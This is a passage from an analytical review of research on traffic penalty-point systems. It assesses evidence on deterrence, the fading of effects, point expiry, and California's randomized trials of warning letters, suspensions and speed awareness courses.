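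If a study ends after 18 months and deaths are still lower, the effect lasted at least 18 months. An average that treats such effects as ending when the study did underestimates how long effects typically last. The claim that effects generally disappear within 18 months is therefore not well supported.

Some effects faded, however. In Italy's Lazio region, the fall in emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths shrank over the following months. Montag found that studies disagreed even within the same country. In Ireland, one study reported a lasting effect and two did not, while in Italy one research group found a lasting effect and three did not. Most of these studies had no comparison country, so changes in fuel prices, the weather or the economy could have made an effect seem to fade or persist.

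### Spain's reform of July 2006

Spain provides a better test than most countries because fines on roads outside towns stayed the same when points began. Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas (2018), in *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety*, used police records of crashes on these roads from July 2004 to June 2008. For each province and day, they counted the drivers in crashes who had committed an offence that carried points or, before the reform, one that would later carry them. Their count of "offenders" therefore leaves out the many drivers who broke rules without crashing.

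They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change at a known date. If $Y_{it}$ is the number of offenders in province $i$ on day $t$, the model is, in simplified form,

$$\ln E[Y_{it}] = \beta P_t + (1-P_t)f_1(t) + P_t f_2(t) + \text{controls}.$$

Here $P_t$ is 0 before the reform and 1 from 1 July 2006. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are smooth curves for the periods before and after the reform. Both equal zero on that date, so $\beta$ measures the jump on that date. The controls include unemployment, fuel prices, holidays and each province's seasonal pattern. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.149, which means 13.8 per cent fewer offenders, since $e^{-0.149} - 1 = -0.138$.

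| Points at stake for the driver that day | Estimated fall in offenders | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| All scored offences | 13.8% | 8.9 to 18.7% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 6 to 16% |
| 6 | 23.9% | 17 to 34% |
| 8 | 29.4% | 17 to 41% |

The number of offenders fell more where more points were at stake, as deterrence would predict. However, the ranges for 6 and 8 points overlap widely, and the groups differ in other ways too. The number of speeding offenders fell by 41 per cent and the number of drink- or drug-driving offenders by 30 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for those who ignored signals. If police or campaigners paid special attention to speed and alcohol, that could explain part of the pattern.

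Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues also found that crashes involving a scored offence fell by 14.2 per cent, injuries in them by 15.1 per cent and deaths by 16.1 per cent. The estimate for deaths is the least certain, ranging from about 3 to 29 per cent.

They then looked at incidents that the reform should not have affected, such as those caused by a driver's sudden illness, a breakdown or a pedestrian's offence. They found no significant fall in these, and no fall in scored offences when they pretended that the reform had begun in July 2008. A general improvement in road safety is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, police may have become less willing to record an offence once it carried points, which would have moved some crashes from the scored to the unscored group. The estimates for unscored crashes were in fact positive, though not statistically significant.

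Suspensions cannot explain much of the fall in Spain either. Fewer than 1 per cent of licences were suspended, and allowing for this barely changed the estimates. Controlling for the number of traffic officers and cameras also made little difference. The early effect therefore seems to come from deterring drivers rather than from taking them off the road.

The evidence that the effect did not fade within two years is less direct. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues estimated the effects using one year of data on each side of the reform, then two, and the effects were mostly as large or larger with two. But both sets of estimates are of the immediate change on the starting date, so neither measures the effect in the second year. The longer period also includes a criminal reform in December 2007, which made some speeding and drink-driving a crime.

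The published version, *Penalty-point system, deterrence and road safety* (2021), deals with this by adding a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in an affected group with those in an unaffected one. In that analysis, deterrence grew over time and the reductions in accidents, injuries and deaths persisted. Together with the results of Aparicio-Izquierdo and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that the effect didn't fade quickly in Spain, though later measures may have helped to sustain the reductions.

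### Seat belts and pedestrians in Italy

Italy introduced points in July 2003. *The deterrent effects of the penalty points system for driving offences* (De Paola, Scoppa and Falcone, 2013) used a regression discontinuity design and estimated that accidents fell by about 9 per cent and deaths by about 30 per cent. According to Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues, these falls came mainly from a sharp drop in 5-point offences, such as failing to wear a seat belt or helmet. Ten-point offences, such as serious speeding and drink-driving, contributed much less.

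The Italian pattern is the reverse of the Spanish one, in which offences carrying more points fell more. One likely reason is that wearing a belt takes almost no effort, while driving more slowly makes every journey longer. Belts and helmets also help people survive crashes more than they prevent them, which would explain why deaths in Italy fell three times as much as accidents. In Spain, the two fell by similar proportions.

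Benedettini and Nicita found a similar difference between offences. Two years after the reform, belt offences were down by about 69 per cent, and speeding and drink-driving offences by about 21 per cent each. The estimated effect on speeding and drink-driving shrank as they included more months of data, while the effect on belts grew. Fines for not wearing a belt rose steeply at the same time, so points alone may not account for the fall in belt offences. Benedettini and Nicita also smoothed their data with a 12-month moving average, which blurs the sudden change they were trying to measure.

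More worryingly, Benedettini and Nicita found that average deaths and injuries among pedestrians rose by 5 per cent between the two years before the reform and the two years after, while those among vehicle occupants fell by 6 per cent. They attribute the rise to offsetting behaviour, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who proposed in 1975 that protected drivers would drive more dangerously. Drivers who also used up their saved points by speeding would add to the danger.

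In the two years after the reform, each 1 per cent fall in seat-belt offences was associated with a 0.34 per cent rise in pedestrian casualties and a 0.28 per cent fall in occupant casualties. There was no such relationship in the two years before the reform.

This is weak evidence that points endangered pedestrians. It comes from national monthly totals, with only about 24 months on each side of the reform and no comparison country. Benedettini and Nicita inferred belt use from police tickets, which also depend on how often officers check. They also counted deaths and injuries together, so the rise among pedestrians could be mostly injuries.

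The evidence that drivers took more risks is weaker still. A 1 per cent fall in belt offences went with only 0.02 per cent more dangerous speeding and 0.007 per cent more drink-driving. On that estimate, the whole 69 per cent fall in belt offences would imply about 2 per cent more dangerous speeding.

Over the whole period, Italy averaged about 26,300 occupant casualties and 1,660 pedestrian casualties a month. On those averages, a 6 per cent fall among occupants is about 1,600 fewer casualties a month, and a 5 per cent rise among pedestrians is about 80 more. The reform could therefore have reduced total harm considerably while shifting some of it onto pedestrians, who had no say in how drivers behaved.

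### Detection and publicity

If a driver expects police or cameras to catch a share $p$ of offences, the expected penalty for one offence is

$$p(F + \Delta),$$

where $F$ is the fine and $\Delta$ is again the driver's loss from having more points. A new points system increases $\Delta$, but this makes little difference if $p$ is close to zero.

This may be what happened in the United Arab Emirates, which introduced points in 2008. In Al Ain, Mehmood compared drivers' speeds in the three months before and after the change and found no significant effect. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño report that Mehmood blamed a lack of effective traffic monitoring. The study covered one city and one kind of offence over a short period. But in many other countries the largest improvements came in the first three months, so the lack of a significant effect in Al Ain is striking.

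The Czech Republic introduced points on the same day as Spain, with a strict system in which drivers lost their licence for a year at 12 points. The same law tripled fines for speeding and gave the police more powers, so its effects can't be attributed to points alone. Montag compared deaths per million cars in Czech regions with those in Austria and western Germany, where traffic law had not changed much. Deaths in these places had followed similar trends before the reform. The ranges below are calculated from Montag's standard errors.

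| Time since the Czech reform | Estimated change in deaths per car | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1st quarter | −33% | −46 to −18% |
| 2nd quarter | −10% | −30 to +16% |
| 3rd quarter | −13% | −35 to +16% |
| 4th quarter | −7% | −24 to +14% |
| 5th to 10th quarters | about 0% | −11 to +12% |

Most of the early fall came in July 2006, when deaths were about 55 per cent lower than expected from the comparison regions. Montag kept measuring after the effect had gone, so this study is much better evidence of fading than one that stops after 18 months. Montag's results rule out a lasting fall of anything like 33 per cent, but do not quite rule out one of 10 per cent, the average that Alonso and colleagues report.

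Montag used only deaths, which are much harder to hide than crashes or injuries, because the law may have changed which accidents drivers reported. Drivers had more reason to settle an accident privately when calling the police could lead to points, and the law also raised the damage threshold for having to report one. Police recorded 14.6 per cent fewer injuries in 2006, while the figure from the health statistics institute hardly changed. Similar problems could affect crash and injury figures from other countries, including Spain and Italy.

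Weaker policing explains only part of the Czech rebound. Police hours spent on traffic enforcement fell by about 22 per cent over 2006 and 2007, and the use of speed guns fell even faster. But enforcement declined gradually, while most of the points system's effect on deaths disappeared within months. Montag suggests that drivers may at first have overestimated the penalties they faced.

The first-year figures fit this explanation. Just over 1,200 people lost their licence while half a million received at least one point, according to Radio Prague's *Has the new road law proved effective?*. Drivers who had expected to lose their licence quickly would have learned that this rarely happened. If so, $p$ and $\Delta$ in the formula should stand for drivers' beliefs, which can change even when enforcement does not.

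Publicity can raise those beliefs before anyone has lost a point. Spain's government began its campaign in January 2006, wrote to about 14 million drivers and advertised heavily in June. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues found fewer offenders in months when more people searched Google for the points system. Controlling for these searches hardly changed the estimated effect of the reform. But the campaign peaked just as points began, so their method cannot fully separate the effect of the publicity from that of the points.

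Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also credit publicity, noting that seven of the nine effects lasting more than a year were in Spain or Italy, which both ran large campaigns. However, their figures for duration are unreliable. Comparing Spain with the Czech Republic gives some evidence that enforcement matters, since the share of Spanish police assigned to traffic stayed at around 7 per cent while Czech enforcement hours fell. This comparison is not conclusive, because it covers only two countries and their laws also differed.

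Italy's points system imposed mild penalties for common offences. A later road homicide law imposed much harsher ones, but only on drivers who injured or killed someone. Bruzzone, Castriota and Tonin (2021), in *Points or Prison?*, found that deaths and injuries fell more under the points system. This suggests that a mild penalty drivers expect to receive can achieve more than a severe one they think will never apply to them. But the points system also had more room to improve safety, because it was introduced when many Italians still drove without a seat belt.

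## Studies that follow individual drivers' records

Records of individual drivers can show who changed their behaviour, which national totals cannot, but they are hard to interpret. A driver with many points has probably earned them by driving worse than other people, and will probably offend more in future. The same driver is also closer to losing the licence and so has more reason to take care. A simple comparison of drivers with few and many points shows only the net result of these two opposing effects, disposition and deterrence.

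### Disposition and deterrence in Quebec

Pinquet and colleagues reason that if drivers ignored the threat of suspension, those with more points would be more careless on average, so the offence rate should never fall as the point total rises. If the rate does fall at some point total, at least some drivers must be taking more care because of their points.

In simplified form, they model driver $i$'s rate of convicted offences at time $t$ as

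$$\lambda_i(t) = h(s)\,\exp\left[x_i(t)\beta + g(n_i(t))\right].$$

Here $n_i(t)$ is the number of points from the last two years, and $x_i(t)$ covers age, sex, licence class, place of residence, past suspensions and the calendar. The function $h$ allows the rate to change with $s$, the time since the driver's total last changed. The function $g$ can take a different value at every total, and the test is whether $g$ ever falls as the total rises.

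The data cover about 1 per cent of Quebec's licence holders. The sample began with 40,000 drivers in 1983, gained about 300 young drivers each year and ran until 1996. For this test, Pinquet and colleagues used only the years 1985 to 1992, before insurance premiums depended on points. The rates below, calculated from their estimates, are relative to the rate for a driver with no points.

| Points in the last two years | Share of drivers | Offence rate | Accident rate |
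|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2.21 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 0.4% | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| 12 | 0.04% | 1.46 | 2.25 |

The offence rate rises up to 7 points and then drops. A driver who goes from 7 points to 9 has a 19 per cent lower rate, even though the extra offence is a sign of a riskier driver. The effect of deterrence alone must therefore be larger than 19 per cent. Deterrence may also lower the rate below 7 points, but this test can detect it only if it outweighs the greater underlying risk of drivers with more points.

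The turning point is where the SAAQ sends its warning letter, so the letter may have mattered as much as the approaching suspension. The suspension threshold also rose from 12 points to 15 in January 1990, so a driver with 9 points was much closer to a ban before then than afterwards. Police could also have caused part of the drop if they were reluctant to ticket drivers who were about to lose their licence, though Pinquet and colleagues doubt that the police had a general policy of this kind.

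The accident data give weaker support. The accident rate keeps rising until 10 points, and the estimates above that are erratic because so few drivers are involved. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that the data may hide an effect because they include crashes that were not the driver's fault. They also suggest that drivers near the threshold may watch out for radar without driving more safely in other ways, in which case the fall in offences would overstate the gain in safety.

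### The 1992 premium reform

After Quebec tied insurance premiums to demerit points in December 1992, the average rate of convicted offences fell 12.5 per cent, from 17.6 to 15.4 per 100 drivers a year. Pinquet and colleagues estimated the fall at 15 per cent after adjusting for drivers' characteristics.

There was no control group, because the SAAQ was the only insurer for bodily injury and the insurance was compulsory, so the reform applied to all similar drivers in Quebec. Anything else that changed around the same time could have contributed to the results. For example, police may have given more warnings instead of tickets once points cost drivers money, which would reduce convictions without changing how anyone drove. Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l’assurance automobile*, found that accidents fell as well as offences. Police leniency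 cannot easily explain the fall in accidents, but accidents in Quebec were already declining before the reform.

Pinquet and colleagues tried to create a comparison from the timing of premiums, which are due every two years on a driver's birthday. The government announced the reform in August 1992, and drivers whose premium was due before December had no new reason to take care until they had paid it. But this difference between drivers lasted only four months, about one driver in twelve was unaffected at any time, and the comparison produced no significant result.

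The fall in offences was also surprisingly large. Pinquet and colleagues calculated that the new premium added only about 12 dollars to the average cost of an offence, on top of an average fine of 130 dollars. A 9 per cent higher penalty would then have reduced offences by 15 per cent. Either something else contributed to the fall, or drivers thought the new scale was harsher than it was. The second explanation fits another result. Because the premium rose in steps, drivers just below a step had much more to lose than others, yet they found no significant difference in response according to the points drivers had collected, as might be expected after a general increase in fines.

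Pinquet and colleagues use these figures to estimate the monetary cost of the threat of suspension. For a driver with more than 7 points, one more offence costs the equivalent of 120 to 195 dollars on top of the fine if the driver discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, and 41 to 56 dollars at 6 per cent. These estimates are rough because they rely on the uncontrolled reform, but they suggest that points add a substantial penalty only for the small minority of drivers with high totals, and that the fine matters more for everyone else.

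### Drivers one offence from suspension in Norway

Norwegian drivers lose their licence for six months if they collect eight points within three years. An experienced driver gets two points for minor speeding and three for most other listed offences. The authorities send a warning letter when a driver reaches four points.

Sagberg, Ingebrigtsen and Sundfør (2016), in *Prikker i førerkort ved trafikkovertredelser*, studied the register entries of 2.8 million experienced drivers who had gone three years without points. They grouped the drivers by the points they collected in the next year, then counted how many received new points or lost their licence the year after. They repeated the analysis with points collected over two years. The shares below come from their published counts.

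| Points collected | New points or licence loss after one year of collecting | After two years of collecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 6 or more | 2.1% | 4.1% |

In Norway, as in Quebec, offending rises with a driver's point total, then falls as the total grows further. *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations* (2017), a journal article on the Norwegian register, attributes the rise to driving style and the fall to deterrence.

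Drivers with four, five and six points are particularly useful to compare because most of them had committed two offences. Two minor speeding offences make four points, one minor and one heavier offence make five, and two heavier offences make six. These groups should therefore differ less in their disposition to offend than drivers with no points differ from drivers with four. But they differ a lot in how close they are to suspension. A driver with four points can commit any single ordinary offence and keep the licence, one with five will lose it for a three-point offence, and one with six will lose it for any offence. All three groups should also have received the warning letter, so the letter alone cannot explain why drivers with six points offended less than those with four.

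The size of the effect is much less certain. The group with six or more points after one year contained only 575 drivers, of whom 12 offended again or lost their licence. After two years, the group was more than three times as large and the drop was much smaller, from 7.4 to 4.1 per cent. The groups may also differ in other ways, since someone caught twice for minor speeding may be a more habitual speeder than someone caught for two other offences.

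The register also had errors. Some drivers kept their licence with eight points or more. Sagberg and colleagues think this happened when officers failed to check the total or when camera cases took a long time to settle. As in Quebec, very few drivers had high totals. Sagberg and colleagues conclude that the effect on the national number of crashes was probably too small to measure.

In a survey that accompanied the register study, 55 per cent of experienced drivers with four points or more said their points had made them much more law-abiding. This is consistent with the register data, but drivers who have recently been penalised have an obvious reason to say they have improved.

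### Denmark and the intervals between offences

Abay (2018), in *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?*, tracks changes in drivers' behaviour using records from before and after Denmark introduced points. The study estimates that drivers with at least one point committed 9 to 34 per cent fewer offences, depending on how many points they had. The response grew as points built up, as the economic models predict. Unlike the Quebec test, this study found a response from the first point.

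In *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies*, Abay and Kahsay (2018) found that the effect faded after the reform's first two years. Conditional suspension, a stricter penalty, had both short-term and long-term effects. They also found that each penalty deterred the type of offence it punished but did not improve driving generally. This casts doubt on the idea that a single total can make someone a safer driver overall, since a driver who gets points for speeding may slow down but still run red lights.

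An older Australian study looked at waiting times instead. Haque (1990), in *Evaluation of the Demerit Points System in Deterring Traffic Offenses*, modelled the time between a driver's detected offences with an exponential distribution, which assumes that the chance of another offence stays constant while the driver waits. Many drivers had not offended again when the data ended. Leaving them out would make the average wait look too short, so the model counts their unfinished waits. In its simplest form, the estimated offence rate is

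$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{k}{T},$$

where $k$ is the number of repeat offences and $T$ is all the time that drivers spent waiting, finished or not. If points deter, the wait between the second and third offences should be longer than the wait between the first and second.

The 63,449 drivers in the study had all committed their second offence within three years of their first. This selection makes the wait between those two offences short even if points have no effect. Suppose every driver offends at a constant rate of 0.15 times a year. The average wait between offences is then 6.7 years, but among drivers whose second offence came within three years of their first, the wait between those two offences averages only 1.4 years. Their wait for a third offence would again average 6.7 years, although nobody had become more careful. A comparison of the two waits is evidence of deterrence only if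 it corrects for this selection.

### Crash risk soon after a penalty

The best-known study of how a penalty affects an individual driver's crash risk comes from Ontario. Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans (2003), in *Traffic-law enforcement and risk of death from motor-vehicle crashes*, identified 8,975 licensed drivers involved in fatal crashes over 11 years. They used a case-crossover design, which compares each person with themselves at another time, so stable traits such as personality and long-standing driving habits cannot explain the result.

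The study compared the month before each driver's crash with the same month a year earlier. In the month before the crash, 135 drivers had a conviction, compared with 204 in the earlier month. These numbers should be about equal if convictions had no effect on crashes. Excluding the six drivers with convictions in both months, who don't help measure the difference, leaves 129 against 198, a ratio of 0.65. The risk of a fatal crash was therefore about 35 per cent lower in the month after a conviction (95 per cent range 20 to 45 per cent).

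The benefit was much smaller by the second month and no longer significant after three to four months. Using other comparison months, up to three years before the crash, gave results similar to those of the main comparison.

Speeding convictions with points were followed by a 51 per cent lower risk, while those without points were followed by no change. But speeding offences that carry points are also more serious, which could explain the difference. The reduction was about the same for drivers with at least four previous convictions as for those with fewer, although the former would generally have had more to lose from another conviction. The study therefore gives some evidence that points make a conviction more effective, but little that drivers respond more as suspension approaches.

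The main result also leaves out 4,861 suspended drivers who were in fatal crashes. Their estimated risk after a conviction was 16 per cent higher, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Later work in Australia used the same design and found the opposite. *Relationship between penalties for road traffic infringements and crash risk in Queensland* (2015) linked penalties, crashes and licence histories for the whole state from 1995 to 2010. According to *Driving offences and risk of subsequent crash in novice drivers*, the study compared the month after a penalty with a similar period 12 months earlier. The odds of a crash were 32 per cent higher after a penalty (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 36 per cent). They were 41 per cent higher for crashes in which the driver was at fault, about twice as high after a drink-driving penalty and about three times as high after a dangerous-driving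 penalty.

Being fined is unlikely to make people drive worse. In the Queensland study's explanation, penalties mark risky episodes in a driver's life. Someone who drinks heavily for a few months, for instance, may be more likely during that time both to get a penalty and to crash. A case-crossover design controls for differences between people but not for such changes within one person. Crash risk in Queensland declined steadily for more than six months after the penalty, as it would if risky episodes gradually ended.

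*Road traffic infringements and crash risk* (2018), a study of drivers aged 40 and over in Victoria, also found that drivers received penalties more often before a crash than in a comparable period. It used a case-case-time-control design, which adds drivers who crash later as a comparison group, to correct for changes over time in how often drivers receive penalties.

Redelmeier and colleagues recognised that police tend to catch drivers who are already likely to crash, and argued that this made their estimate too low. If so, the true benefit in Ontario was larger than 35 per cent, which makes the contrast with Queensland harder to explain. The Ontario study covered only fatal crashes, and its main analysis excluded suspended drivers. It also measured the risk period from the conviction, which may come some time after the offence, when a period of risky driving has partly passed. None of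 these differences clearly explains the gap.

The Australian results do not rule out deterrence, since drivers might have crashed even more without the penalty. But they mean that the Ontario figure is not a safe estimate of the effect of a conviction elsewhere. They are also a reason for authorities to take recent offences seriously even if the penalty deters nobody, because a recent offence can indicate that a driver is currently unusually dangerous.

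### What happens when points expire

Expiry rules depend on this evidence more than on anything else in these records, but little of it directly concerns expiry. A direct test would compare drivers' offending before and after their points lapse with that of similar drivers whose points remain.

The most relevant data come from Quebec, where points expire two years after the offence. The economic model predicts that drivers relax as their offences age, so their offence rate should rise. Pinquet and colleagues found that the rate generally fell as time passed since a driver's point total last changed, even among drivers who still had points. Their explanation is that drivers who go longer without an offence tend to be more careful by disposition, and that this outweighed any loss of caution. The result supports giving old offences less weight when judging how risky a driver is, but it does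 not show how much drivers relax or whether they offend more once the points have gone.

In Quebec, each premium payment reset the point count used for the next premium to zero, so drivers could know exactly when those points would stop affecting their premiums. Drivers' response to the reform had no clear link to that count, which suggests that few kept track of it. Points that lapsed from the licence record without any notice from the SAAQ would have been even harder to track.

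The Ontario and Danish studies suggest that the effect of a penalty can wear off while the record remains. In Ontario, the reduction in fatal crashes had faded after three or four months, but convictions stayed on the public record for at least two years. If drivers forget a penalty that quickly, keeping points for years must work mainly by bringing repeat offenders closer to suspension. The fading in Denmark is harder to interpret because Abay and Kahsay measured it from the start of the reform. Drivers may have relaxed as their points aged, or the new system may have lost its novelty.

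Norway deletes ordinary points after three years and deletes the points behind a suspension when the driver gets the licence back, according to Statens vegvesen's *Penalty points on your driving licence*. About 20,000 experienced drivers lost their licence during the three years that Sagberg and colleagues studied, some for reasons other than points. Sagberg and colleagues had only grouped totals, without the dates of each driver's offences and suspensions, so they could not tell how these drivers behaved afterwards and recommend that future research examine this. Even with the dates, it would be difficult to separate the effect of a clean record from that of the ban.

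General amnesties such as South Korea's could provide a better test because they clear points of different ages on a single date. Researchers could compare drivers who had points just before the amnesty with drivers who had none, and see whether the gap in their offending changed. If an amnesty also returned licences to suspended drivers, researchers would need to analyse those drivers separately, since putting them back on the road could increase crashes even if nobody else drove less carefully. Repeated amnesties could also weaken deterrence in advance if drivers come to expect them.

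## Trials of warning letters, courses and suspensions

Warning letters and bans go mostly to frequent offenders, so their effects are as hard to isolate as those of a high points total. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) solved this problem by randomly choosing which eligible drivers to act against. It ran these trials from 1976 to 1994 and resumed them in 2005.

### How California ran its trials

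California gives one point for a minor conviction, or for a crash that was at least partly the driver's fault, and two points for a major conviction such as drunk driving. The DMV then takes up to four steps. Driver numbers are for the financial year 2007/08.

| Measure | What triggers it | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 2 points in 1 year, 4 in 2 or 6 in 3 | 212,328 |
| Notice of intent to suspend, a sterner letter | 3 points in 1 year, 5 in 2 or 7 in 3 | 43,815 |
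| Probation and suspension, with a hearing on request | 4 points in 1 year, 6 in 2 or 8 in 3 | 31,777 |
| Longer suspension or revocation | an offence or at-fault crash during probation | 13,909 |

The trials began because legislators doubted that warning letters, courses and suspensions worked. According to Peck and Healey (1995), *California's Negligent Operator Treatment Program Evaluation System, 1976-1995*, the legislature cut the state's programme for negligent drivers from the budget in the 1970–71 session, then restored it on condition that the Department of Motor Vehicles evaluate it regularly. Marsh (1971), in *Modifying Negligent Driving Behavior*, had already run a trial that randomly assigned 15,290 drivers to a control group or to various letters, meetings and hearings.

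A control group means taking no action against some risky drivers. Peck and Healey argue that this was justified because nobody knew whether the measures worked, and because wrongly abolishing a useful programme would have put far more people at risk. In October 1994, a pickup truck hit three people in Orange County, killing one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV Takes a Bad Detour*, the DMV would have suspended the driver's licence if its computer had not put him in the control group. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the DMV's director ended the trial because of the controversy.

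The trial that began in 2005 withheld action for less time. *Enhanced Negligent Operator Treatment Evaluation System Program Effectiveness Report #1* (Gebers, 2009) describes a "delayed-treatment" group, whose members received the letter or hearing as soon as they had another conviction or at-fault crash. The group contained a random 4 per cent of drivers due a first letter, 17 per cent of those due a notice of intent and 20 per cent of those due probation. The DMV refused to delay action against drivers who had broken their probation, so the trial did not directly test the harshest measure.

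The trial covered 260,647 drivers. Gebers kept drivers in their assigned group even if a letter never reached them, because removing those drivers from only one group would have made the comparison unfair.

### What the letters and hearings achieved

The table compares this trial with the last one before the 1994 crash. *Negligent-Operator Treatment Evaluation System Program Effectiveness Report #7* (Marsh and Healey, 1995) reports the results of that earlier trial, based on 338,743 drivers. The table shows the change in the share of drivers who had at least one crash or traffic citation. The follow-up is six months, except for crashes after probation, where it is a year. Where there are two figures for 2005–07, the first is for the DMV's standard letter and the second for a redesigned one.

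| Measure | Crashes, 1991–94 | Crashes, 2005–07 | Citations, 1991–94 | Citations, 2005–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | −4.4% | −2.4%, −4.6% | −5.3% | −2.5%, −5.0% |
| Notice of intent | −0.8% | −4.1%, −8.0% | −3.9% | −3.2%, −6.3% |
| Probation and hearing | −11.6% | −14.4% | −12.0% | −13.9% |

Probation reduced crashes in both trials. In the later one, 58.2 of every 1,000 drivers in the delayed group crashed within a year, compared with 49.8 of every 1,000 put on probation.

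The evidence that letters prevent crashes is weaker. The redesigned warning letter cut the number of drivers who crashed from 43.0 to 41.1 per 1,000. By a simple calculation, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 4 per 1,000 between groups of this size. Gebers reports the result as statistically significant, but accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5 per cent. In the earlier trial, the warning letter had a significant effect at the 5 per cent level, but the notice of intent did not. The two letters had the same wording at that time, so drivers who received the notice had often already read the same text.

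Gebers calls the old letters impersonal and hard to read. The redesigned letters suggested specific ways to change and drew on the Transtheoretical Model, which treats giving up a habit as a series of stages. Drivers sent the new warning letter later got fewer citations than those sent the old one, which suggests that wording matters, but the difference in crashes was too small to be sure of.

Warning letters are still worth sending even if they prevent very few crashes. Each one cost the DMV 87 cents, and Gebers cites an average cost of about $7,500 for a crash that causes only damage or minor injury, so the letters pay for themselves if one in about 8,600 prevents a crash. Gebers estimates that the redesigned letter would prevent one crash for every 490 sent, at a cost of $424 per crash prevented, compared with $1,735 for probation. A study of Oregon's programme, summarised by TREC, a transport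 research centre in Portland, recommended bringing back warning letters for the same reason.

The effects did not last long. In the 1991–94 trial, the first letter no longer had a visible effect on crashes after six months, and probation stopped adding to its benefit after nine or ten months. In the later trial, the effect of probation lasted at least a year.

California also changed the programme in response to the trials. By about 1980, the group meetings it then held for drivers with four points in a year were becoming less effective. From 1983, the DMV sent its first letter at two points instead of three and suspended more licences. Peck and Healey report that the number of drivers it acted against each year rose from 181,000 to 611,000, and crashes prevented rose from 640 to 2,800. Most of this gain came from reaching more drivers, since crashes prevented per 1,000 drivers rose only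 from about 3.5 to 4.6.

All these figures are for specific deterrence and incapacitation among the fewer than 3 per cent of Californian drivers who had enough points to qualify. The trials could not measure any effect on drivers who behaved well to avoid a warning letter, course or suspension.

### Why suspension works best

Evidence from elsewhere gives a similar ranking. *Problem driver remediation* (Masten and Peck, 2004) combined 35 studies of 106 measures for repeat offenders, excluding those for drink-driving. Warning letters, group meetings, individual hearings and suspensions significantly reduced both crashes and violations, but handing out educational material alone did not.

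In an earlier version of the paper, published in 2003, Masten and Peck report that all the measures taken together reduced crashes by an average of about 6 per cent and violations by about 8 per cent over a year. Suspension and revocation reduced crashes by 17 per cent and violations by 21 per cent. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are only a rough guide to what a particular programme would achieve.

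They also found only a weak correlation, 0.30, between a measure's effect on violations and its effect on crashes. A programme that halves speeding tickets may therefore reduce crashes by much less. This is a reason for caution about the studies of courses below, because some of them measure only offences.

Suspension can prevent crashes through incapacitation alone, by making people drive less, even if they don't stop altogether. Masten and Peck think that less driving, more careful driving during the ban, or both could explain much or all of its effect. If a ban lasts six months and drivers then return to normal, a 17 per cent fall in crashes over the whole year requires a 34 per cent fall during the ban. Drivers could achieve that by giving up about a third of their usual driving. Those who still drive also have a reason to avoid police attention.

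California's experience also suggests that suspension adds to the effect of a hearing. Before late 1988, the DMV suspended 3 per cent of the drivers who attended one. Afterwards it suspended 51 per cent, and the combined reduction in crashes and citations grew. However, the DMV also dropped the group part of the hearing and extended the individual part from about 10 minutes to 30, so the suspensions may not account for all of the improvement.

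Suspension works much less well on people who have already ignored one. In 1991, California began giving two points for driving while suspended, which had carried none. The share of drivers facing probation who had such a conviction rose from 8.8 to 49.2 per cent. Marsh and Healey found little or no reduction in crashes among those with such a conviction, and only 18 per cent of them came to their hearings, compared with 42 per cent of the others. They recommended reversing the change or dealing with these drivers outside the points system, since the threat of another suspension meant little to them.

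### Speed awareness courses in England and Wales

Most police forces in England and Wales offer drivers caught slightly over the speed limit a four-hour course instead of a fine and three points. Drivers are usually eligible if they exceeded the limit by no more than 10 per cent plus 9 mph and have not taken the course in the past three years. Unlike in ordinary redemption, the points never reach the record, but the question is still whether training can safely replace them.

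*Impact Evaluation of the National Speed Awareness Course* (Barrett, 2018), a study with the research company Ipsos MORI and the University of Leeds, used the records of 2.2 million drivers from 2012 to 2017. About 1.4 million of them accepted the course and 192,000 did not. Police caught about 21 per cent of the drivers who accepted, and 23 per cent of those who did not, speeding again within three years.

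The drivers who turned down the course were already more likely to have a previous motoring conviction than those who took it (2.7 per cent against 1.6 per cent). After adjusting for this and other recorded differences, Barrett found that people who took the course were 23 per cent less likely to reoffend within six months and 9 per cent less likely within three years. But the records did not cover drivers' attitudes, and more conscientious drivers may be more willing to give up four hours to learn about speeding.

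A second comparison deals better with self-selection. Barrett looked at drivers within 3 mph of the top speed for eligibility, where a difference of 1 mph could decide whether someone was offered a course. Drivers just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be much alike. The course reduced reoffending by about 12 per cent after six months, roughly half the first estimate, and the effect did not fade noticeably over three years. Self-selection may explain some of the gap between the two estimates, though the second applies only to the fastest drivers who qualified.

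Barrett also used the distance from each driver's home to the nearest course, reasoning that a long journey puts people off attending but should not affect how they drive later. This method gave a reduction in reoffending of 21 per cent after six months and 7 per cent after three years. But statistical tests suggested that distance might affect reoffending directly, perhaps because rural and urban drivers behave differently.

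None of these comparisons separates the effect of the teaching from that of the threat of future points. Drivers who have taken the course can't take it again for three years, so another speeding offence in that time will normally bring points. Those who accepted points the first time can still choose the course next time, and about 27,000 drivers who had not accepted the first offer later took it. The course may therefore reduce speeding partly because drivers can't use it to avoid points again for three years. However, drivers who took the points were three points closer to disqualification, which gave them a different reason not to speed.

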